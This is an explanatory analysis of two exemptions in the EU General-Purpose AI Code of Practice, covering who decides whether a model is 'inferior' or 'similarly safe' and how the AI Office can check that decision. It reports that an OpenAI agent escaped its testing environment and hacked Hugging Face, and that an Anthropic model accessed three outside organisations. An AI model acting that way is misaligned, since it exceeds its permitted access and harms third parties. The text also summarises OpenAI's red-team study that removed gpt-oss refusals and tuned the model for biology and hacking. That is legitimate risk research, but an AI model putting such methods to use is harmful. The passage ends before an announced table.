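# Who judges whether an AI model is less capable under the EU Code of Practice exemptions, and whether the judgement can be checked

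## The two exemptions that turn on comparing models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It gives those companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Two clauses in its Safety and Security Chapter exempt a model from certain duties based on how it compares with another model. One exempts a model from the security duties if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download. The other exempts a model from outside testing and some reporting if it is about as safe as an earlier model.

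The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, regulates, among other things, general-purpose AI models. These can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The strictest duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Act currently presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That threshold is fixed while the best models keep improving, so a model can cross it and still be much less capable than others, including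 some that are free to download. Providers of models in that position have the most obvious use for the exemptions.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these providers, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. The AI Office also appointed the thirteen independent experts who led the drafting of the Code, which involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and the member states. Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs (a "signatory") has less administrative work, because the Commission then concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

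In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to identify the systemic risks it poses, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). The risks identified must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each of the two exemptions lifts only some of these requirements.

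### The security exemption

Commitment 6 obliges signatories to protect a model, and the physical infrastructure around it, against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A one-sentence exemption covers any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable parameters. Parameters, often called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without asking its developer.

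Samwald and colleagues give no reason for the sentence, but it can probably be explained by the commitment's purpose, which is to limit the harm a leaked or stolen model could cause. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one can be downloaded for free, so spending money to guard the weaker model adds little safety. The next sentence of the commitment fits this reading. It ends the security duties once the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, when there is no longer anything secret to protect.

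The exemption covers the whole commitment, so the signatory does not have to define a "Security Goal", its statement of which attackers it means to withstand, for an exempt model. For any other model, that goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The glossary describes those outsiders as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation, who already have attack infrastructure but start without access to the company.

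The measures in Appendix 4 also no longer apply. Some are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates. Others protect the model's weights directly, with a register of every device that stores them, strong encryption, specially protected hardware for running the model, and a limit on how many people can access them. The appendix includes background checks on staff, and sandboxes (closed computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself out. Its last part covers showing that these measures work, through outside security reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws.

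The theft argument does not explain everything on that list. Under Appendix 4, signatories must also check training data for signs of tampering, to guard against sabotage. The exemption removes this check along with the rest, even though a saboteur who corrupts a mediocre model can hurt its users whether or not a better model is free to download. The provider must still meet its other commitments, including deciding whether the model's overall risk is acceptable, so it could not ignore sabotage it foresaw, but it would have no specific security measure to follow.

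The sentence does not define a test for "inferior" or specify how much less capable the model must be. It does not single out any area of risk, so it is unclear how to treat a model that is weaker in general ability but stronger in, say, hacking. It also does not specify who decides whether a model is inferior.

Commitment 6 is a little more definite about the stronger model, which must have downloadable parameters. It sets no condition on who developed that model, what licence it has, or whether anyone has placed it on the EU market. However, the glossary defines "model" throughout the chapter as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the stronger model must also belong to that class. One such model is enough, so each stronger open release can enlarge the group of exempt models. That group is unlikely to shrink, because nobody can recall a file from everyone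 who has copied it.

Under Commitment 6, the security duties apply to a model only if no open-weight model is more capable. This rule is easy to misstate. A template safety framework from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, limits the security requirement to models with capabilities "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model" (METR, 2025). Taken literally, that could include any model that matches even one weak open-weight model, and nearly all models do.

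### The similarity exemption

The second clause, in Appendix 2, concerns a "safe reference model" and the model that the signatory wants to treat as "similarly safe or safer". Each model has to meet three conditions, which the signatory must assess separately for each systemic risk.

A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. Second, the signatory must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (the tools and access it has) and safety mitigations. Under Appendix 2, the signatory is assumed to have this knowledge if it developed the model itself or has all the information it would need to carry out the full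 assessment, including the model's parameters. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A reference model can also meet the history condition if it was launched before 10 July 2025, even if it has never been assessed under the Code. Its provider may not yet have brought it into line with the AI Act, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The public is then protected by the knowledge condition and the absence of grounds for concern, but such grounds are less likely to be found in a model that nobody has examined closely. This option becomes less useful over time, because a new model that relies on it can be no riskier than one from mid-2025 or earlier, and few providers at the frontier will want to build such a model.

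The model that seeks the exemption has to pass these tests:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario in which the model could cause the harm in question, compared with the reference.
2. On relevant benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), all of its scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error.
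3. The signatory knows of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, but they may also be "light-weight", a term the glossary does not define. Every relevant score counts, so an average is not enough. However, the signatory may disregard a minor increase in capabilities that does not materially increase risk, so a model that scores slightly higher than its reference model on one benchmark can still qualify.

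For the second and third of these tests, and for its knowledge of the reference, the signatory must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for uncertainty, for instance from measurement errors or gaps in what it knows about the reference. Samwald and colleagues give no figure for the margin. It is not obvious how the margin fits with the benchmark test, because the test accepts a score equal to the reference's, while the margin requires some distance between the signatory's evidence and the limit. A cautious provider would want its model to score clearly lower, or would look for evidence beyond the scores, but a less cautious one could point to the words "lower than or equal to".

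Appendix 2 also leaves open whether a model that has qualified as similar can then serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a provider could make a series of small capability increases that add up to a sizeable gap from the model originally assessed in full. No sentence rules this out, but there are two arguments against reading the appendix that way. The appendix describes the waived duties as "exempted" parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model excused from them has not completed that assessment and so fails the history condition. The chapter's recitals also direct signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

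A reference model can lose its status, for example because new evidence suggests its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model. If it finds none, it must treat the dependent model as subject to the whole chapter and complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This rule does not prevent the dependent model from staying on the market and keeping its reliefs in the meantime.

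The exemption lifts the following duties. The scope of the claim that a signatory has to make differs from one to the next.

| Duty lifted | Where | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | Appendix 3.5 | For the risk in question |
| Give such evaluators free access after release | Measure 3.5 | For the same risk |
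| Update the Model Report at least every six months | Measure 7.6 | For every risk the signatory has identified |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report | Measure 10.2 | Not specified risk by risk |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Measure 10.2 | For all of the signatory's models |

The two duties at the top matter most. An independent external evaluator is a person or body that does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management. Without the exemption, the signatory must have adequately qualified independent evaluators test the model before it goes on the market, unless it has searched early and found none. After release, it must keep giving an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable versions and to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. It must also share any chains of thought, the written reasoning that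 some models produce before they answer. A provider that successfully claims similarity for a risk may therefore be the only party to have tested the model for that risk with this depth of access.

The remaining reliefs are limited. The six-monthly update is required only for a signatory's most capable models, and a signatory must still update its report whenever something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Publication is required only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory must still assess the model itself and submit a Model Report that justifies the similarity claim.

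### How the comparisons differ

A provider compares only the models' overall capabilities under Commitment 6, whereas under Appendix 2 it assesses each risk separately and also considers a model's tendencies, tools and safeguards. A model can therefore qualify for one exemption and not the other. A weak model with poor safeguards might be exempt from the security duties because an open-weight model is more capable, yet not count as similarly safe. Conversely, a slightly cheaper variant of a company's own leading closed model could well qualify as similarly safe, since the original is a natural reference model, but the company must still secure the variant under Commitment 6 if no open-weight model is more capable.

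The two exemptions also treat ties differently. A model that exactly equals its reference can be "similarly safe", but a model that exactly equals the best freely downloadable model is not, in ordinary English, inferior to it. Commitment 6 has no safety margin and no counterpart to the six-month rule, so it does not specify what a provider must do if later training makes an exempt model more capable than the open model it once trailed. Presumably the exemption ends immediately, because its condition no longer holds, and the provider must then put a full set of security measures in place for weights it may have guarded only lightly.

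The glossary defines "model" for both comparisons. A model usually exists in many versions, which may be fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular purposes, have access to different tools, or have stronger or weaker safeguards. In most of the chapter, "model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. For comparisons, explicitly including those in Commitment 6 and Appendix 2, Samwald and colleagues use the word more narrowly to mean "a single model version".

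On the more protective reading, an exemption also applies to single versions, so a provider with a strong version and a weak one could claim the security exemption only for the weak one and would have to keep protecting the other. On the looser reading, one weak version could qualify the whole family for the exemption. The glossary does not specify which version a provider must put forward. The choice matters a good deal for security, because a thief who steals weights does not have to use them in the form the provider sells.

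### From the drafts to the final text

As far as the published drafts show, neither exemption was part of the original plan. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying any model with systemic risk, with the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. The quoted sentence makes no exception for models that resemble earlier ones.

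Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) followed with *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024. In its opening pages, they wrote that they were assuming only a small number of models would have systemic risk. If that turned out to be wrong, they might need a more detailed system of tiers to concentrate the commitments on the models with the largest or most severe risks. They also warned that measures should be robust against attempts at circumvention and should avoid unnecessary proxy terms and metrics, a warning that is relevant to any exemption.

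A precursor to the similarity exemption appeared in March 2025, when Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) introduced "safely derived models" in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They explained in a note that they wanted to spare providers from repeating the same risk analysis for different versions of one model. They were also "keenly aware" that too broad a definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on derived models. Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing open models, many of which are derived from others.

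The March version was much stricter than the next one. The new model had to be derived directly from the reference model, then called the "safe originator model", for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. The originator had to have gone through the Code's own risk process, with no alternative for models already on the market. As now, the new model's benchmark scores could be no higher than the originator's, but the benchmarks had to measure general capabilities, and sufficiently qualified evaluators had to run them. The provider could not have made any change that was meant to, or foreseeably could, raise general capabilities.

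The final text no longer requires the two models to belong to the same family. A signatory can compare any two models, even from different companies, provided it knows the reference model well enough. The final text also adds an alternative for older models and allows signatories to disregard minor increases in capability. The knowledge requirement did become stricter, at least on paper. The March draft assumed sufficient knowledge of any fully open-source model, whereas the final text assumes it only where the signatory has everything a full assessment would need.

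The function of the clause also changed, which may matter more than the change in its conditions. In the third draft, from March, it mainly let a provider rely on the evaluation result for the originator instead of running the evaluation again. It also excused derived models from one planning document and could justify a less detailed Model Report. The list of commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a separate exception from external assessment for a model that "can be deemed sufficiently safe". By July, the drafters had made similarity the test for waiving external evaluation. They had also brought back six-monthly updates of Model Reports, with similarity as one of the grounds for exemption. Some readers had found such a duty in the second draft, and the third had replaced it with updates after material changes.

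The security exemption is more recent. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applied the security commitment to every model with systemic risk. Providers had to meet at least "SL3", a level from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which the draft equated with stopping well-resourced non-state attackers. The closest the draft came to an exception was letting providers set priorities by risk, so that they could protect the later stages of a model in training before the earlier ones. It did not ask for any comparison with open-weight models. The drafters therefore added the sentence about inferior capabilities between March and July 2025, in the same round in which they replaced SL3 with a goal that each signatory defines for itself.

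The drafters explained their changes to the third draft in notes under the individual measures. The final chapter has no such notes, or any other explanation of why they widened one exemption and added the other. Its recitals contain a general principle that the effort put into assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risk, and that signatories need not duplicate assessments that still hold. That principle easily justifies the original idea of reusing evidence, but it is a weaker justification for letting a provider skip outside evaluators based on a comparison with another company's model.

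## Who decides under the rules now in force

Under the Code, the provider decides whether its own model qualifies for either exemption, and the exemption applies immediately. The AI Office does not have to confirm that decision before or after the model goes on the market, but it can question it later using the Commission's powers under the AI Act. National authorities cannot intervene, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. However, the AI Office is unlikely to question a claim it does not know about, and it receives far more information under the Code about one exemption than about the other.

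### What the provider has to report

The company itself first judges whether its model is similarly safe, by comparing it with the reference model before launch. If it concludes that it is, Measure 7.3 requires it to justify in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria in Appendix 2. Measure 7.4 also requires any signatory that used no external evaluator to justify not using one.

The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) also requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and to explain how the signatory ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities. Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The benchmarks behind a similarity claim count as model evaluations, so an official who reads the report should be able to see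 the new model's scores and spot crude errors, such as a low score caused by a software fault.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the day the model goes on the market. A signatory may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, but it can omit both justifications for the similarity claim. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns why no outsider tested it. The AI Office does not have to approve the full report, and the signatory does not have to wait for a reply.

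The Code does not require a provider to justify the security exemption in the Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe their Security Goal, their security measures and how the measures meet the goal. But an exempt model needs no Security Goal, so the provider could presumably leave that part of the report blank. An official might notice the gap and ask about it, but the provider does not have to volunteer which open-weight model it considers superior or show the two models' scores side by side.

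Some of the reasoning may reach the AI Office indirectly, because every Model Report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list vulnerability to theft among the possible sources of such risks, so a signatory that guards its weights lightly arguably has to explain in the report why a theft would do little harm. A careful provider would include the comparison with another model there, but a less careful one could discuss theft without naming any other model.

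Otherwise, only the general record-keeping duty in Measure 10.1 applies. Signatories must keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the chapter. A decision to leave a model outside Commitment 6 is surely a key decision, since the glossary counts security measures as mitigations.

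However, a signatory can leave the records scattered and compile them only when the AI Office asks. Measure 10.1 is stricter about certain other documents, which signatories must keep up to date and retain for at least ten years. These include a detailed description of the model's safety mitigations, but not of its security mitigations. It is unclear whether the ten-year period also applies to records of key decisions.

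### Whether satisfying the Code is enough

The security duty comes from Article 55(1) of the AI Act, not from the Code. The article requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and it makes no exception for models less capable than a freely available one. The Code is voluntary and cannot amend an EU regulation. It acknowledges in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

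The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, confirmed this in July 2026. Its recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, which official European standards can provide, an authority must treat a company as compliant unless the authority can show otherwise. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company's model is inferior to an open-weight model and still conclude that the company has broken the law.

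Whether that conclusion would survive a challenge in court depends largely on what "adequate" means. The Act's recitals refer to security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks involved, so a provider could argue that ordinary office security is adequate for a model that nobody has a reason to steal. This is a good argument about theft, though a much weaker one about sabotage, or about a model that trails an open-weight model in general but is better at something dangerous.

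The provider could also argue from fairness. The Commission assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025, including the exemption, and the recital that denies codes a presumption of conformity also states that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. The Act allows a fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. A company that compared the models honestly and kept its evidence would have a reasonable defence. The AI Office could probably reject such a claim for the future, but would struggle to punish the provider for the months when it relied on the Code.

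The similarity exemption has a stronger legal basis than the security exemption. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but it does not require them to hire outsiders. The Act's recitals mention internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". A provider that claims similarity is therefore excused mainly from a requirement the Code added, whereas one that claims the security exemption stops following the Code's measures for a duty the Act itself imposes. Yet only the similarity claim needs a written justification.

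The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty without a court case by issuing guidance. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. That guidance could define "inferior" or state that the AI Office expects to see the comparison in the Model Report.

### The powers to challenge a claim

The AI Office would normally start with documents. Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information. It would learn most of what the Code leaves unreported by asking which open-weight model the provider relied on and which tests it used. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine for that alone.

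If the documents are not sufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, whether or not it suspects a breach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission request much more access than a customer gets. The Commission can request the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

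This would be enough to repeat a provider's comparison. For a security claim, the AI Office needs the provider's cooperation for only one of the two models, because it can download the other. A similarity claim may be harder to check if the reference model belongs to a different company, because the AI Office could then need access to closed models from two providers.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert does not meet the criteria. In external evaluation under the Code, by contrast, the signatory selects the evaluator and has to explain its choice.

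Article 93, which covers corrective measures, is of limited help in enforcing the security duty. It allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but not with Article 55, which contains the security duty. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

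If the AI Office found that a supposedly inferior model was slightly better than the best open-weight model, the exemption would not apply. But a small lead might not amount to a serious concern about systemic risk, and a recall would seem excessive. The Commission would probably try to persuade the provider to improve its security. If, during their dialogue, a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

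The Commission can instead fine a provider under Article 101 for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as noted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A mistaken claim to an exemption is not itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that the provider had breached a duty in the Act, such as the one in Article 55.

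The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents on which the findings rely, with business secrets removed. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. In urgent cases, such as those involving a risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a *prima facie* (first-sight) finding of an infringement.

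The procedural rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the official text. They give the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years begin only when it ends, so the period does not start while a provider is still wrongly leaving a model unprotected.

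Article 90 also allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk classification. In the summer of 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible breaches in the year before its own powers took effect. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, only two months before that year ended. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists model classification and evaluation methods among their subjects.

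An alert would be an awkward way to challenge an exemption. A wrongly claimed exemption is not in itself one of the two grounds for an alert, so the panel would have to argue that the model poses a concrete risk. The panel would also have to find out about the claim, which may not be public. A security claim would be public only if the provider chose to disclose it, and a provider that claims similarity may not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it must substantiate that request too.

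### How the AI Act handles similar claims

The AI Act has two other procedures for a provider that believes its product deserves lighter treatment. Both give the authorities more information than the security exemption does.

Article 52 sets out how a model is classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may add "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, it rejects the arguments and the model counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. A provider that disagrees with such a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

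The evidence under Article 52 could be much the same as for the security exemption. A provider might show that its model used a great deal of computing power in training but is far less capable than the most advanced models. Success under Article 52 frees the provider from all the systemic-risk duties, which may justify the stricter procedure. But the stricter procedure also gives providers an incentive to avoid the Commission's review. A provider that doubts the Commission would accept its arguments can notify the model without contesting the classification, claim the security exemption, and obtain part of the same relief on its own judgement.

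Article 6 covers AI systems, the products people use, rather than the models inside them. Systems used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or education, normally count as high-risk and must meet strict requirements. Under Article 6(3), the provider can conclude that its system does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As with the Code's exemptions, this conclusion takes effect without anyone's approval. Under Article 6(4), however, the provider must document its assessment before launch, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. An authority that disagrees can require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules faces a fine.

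In 2026, the European Parliament and Council reduced the information that providers must register but kept the registration requirement, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often authorities overrule a provider.

| Provider's claim | Who decides first | What the authority receives without asking | What the authority can do |
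|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior to an open-weight model (Commitment 6) | Provider | No specific justification | Question the claim later |
| Similarly safe or safer (Appendix 2) | Provider | A justification in the Model Report | Question the claim later |
| No systemic risk (Article 52) | Commission | A notification with the provider's arguments | Accept or reject the arguments |
| System not high-risk (Article 6(3)) | Provider | An entry in the EU database | Request the assessment and overrule it |

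The similarity exemption works much like Article 6(3), but it requires a fuller report to the authority and gives the public less information. The security exemption differs from the other three because a company that considers a systemic-risk model not worth protecting under Commitment 6 does not have to notify anyone of that decision. By comparison, a company that considers its tool for reformatting job applications harmless will still have to register it.

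### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on others' models, so an employee who knows of a doubtful exemption claim can report it.

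Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. The Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and then fine the company if it still does not reply.

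The two exemptions can remove the requirements to protect a model against theft and to give external evaluators access. A provider that had relied on either exemption would have found it hard to answer these questions fully without mentioning it. The AI Office may therefore already have received its first explanation of why a model is "inferior". The replies are not public, and neither Virkkunen nor Mätzler mentioned the exemptions.

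The AI Office sent its next requests after a series of security incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Drawing on the Euronews report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office was therefore willing to ask for more than a company chose to submit, at least after a public incident.

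Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these cases, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The answer will also matter for security claims. Commitment 6 covers a model's whole life, including development, but if the Act does not cover models still in testing, the AI Office will have little power over how a provider guards them, whether or not an exemption applies.

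As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was expected to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic but had not done so. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies formally and could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

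None of these inquiries is publicly known to concern either exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been asked how they contained their models and whom the breaches affected. Both companies are unlikely to claim the security exemption for their leading closed models, since they would have to argue that a free model is better. A dispute over the word "inferior" is more likely to involve a provider with a less advanced model, which attracts less attention from the press and perhaps from the AI Office.

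## The case for leaving the judgement to the provider

One argument for letting a provider judge its own model is that it knows what went into the training data, which versions exist and how the model's scores changed during development. It can also usually test versions that outsiders rarely see, such as one trained to answer every request. It can finish the comparison before release and reuse an earlier result that still holds, without showing its weights or trade secrets to anyone.

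The recitals of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, support parts of this argument. They call for proportionality, the reuse of assessments that still hold, and simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. These principles favour light procedures, but they do not settle who should decide, since an official could also make a quick and proportionate check.

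The argument about time is stronger. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and they suggest a public call of 20 business days as one way to look for outside evaluators. Doing one after the other would take a provider about eight weeks, which is a long delay for a slightly cheaper variant of a model that outsiders have already tested. The provider has to run lighter tests throughout development anyway, so its staff may know well before launch whether the variant is less capable.

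The argument about secrecy is weaker. Appendix 3 acknowledges that deeper access for testers can put a model's security at risk. But external evaluators must have procedures for protecting information and agree to keep confidential any commercial secrets they need to see, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever a signatory sends to the AI Office. Showing an official two sets of benchmark scores also reveals little about how the provider built the model.

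### What companies asked for during the drafting

Microsoft set out much of this case in two papers on drafts of the Code. Its German subsidiary sent them to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying.

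In the April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. It argued that few outsiders are experts in the systemic risks of models, that the science of evaluation is young, and that nobody yet has well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test is valid. It concluded that a mandate would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment before launch only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models and the provider lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors.

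The final Code still requires external evaluation, but its exceptions for similarly safe models and for providers that search for an external evaluator and fail to find one resemble parts of that list. The second exception already deals with the shortage of experts, so the shortage is a weak reason to trust a provider's own safety comparison as well.

In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to reports every six months because it expected them to divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It also objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, because companies normally give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. As alternatives, it proposed independent research, responsible disclosure of flaws, and bug bounties (rewards for finding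 them). Its complaints about trade secrets mostly concerned other duties, such as describing a model's architecture and each stage of its training.

Other companies and trade groups made broader complaints of the same kind. Twelve digital associations found the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice*. Google agreed to sign the final Code but warned about "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets", as quoted in PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign EU's AI Code of Practice*.

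Some industry groups thought the final text had improved. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed its flexibility and its protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bitkom, a German digital industry association, was pleased that the safety rules now focus on results and give providers more freedom to choose their methods.

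Microsoft could not have defended the security exemption in either paper, because the drafts did not yet contain it. Its arguments are about the cost of outside testing and frequent reports, so they support the similarity exemption much more directly. They give little reason to excuse a provider from telling the AI Office which open-weight model it considers superior.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

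In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which shows how much a provider can do with its own knowledge and tools. The researchers examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was about to release. OpenAI was not claiming an exemption under the Code, but it had to make the same two kinds of comparison, with an earlier model of its own and with the best open-weight models.

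The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build such a model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers over others. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none.

They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and practised on public and internal sets of biology questions. It also had to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve exploiting a weakness in a system to find hidden text.

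The main closed model for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at the "High" level could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The table compares the tuned biology version with human experts and with these models on OpenAI's four internal tests. The expert scores are OpenAI's main baselines, and it did not calculate them all the same way.

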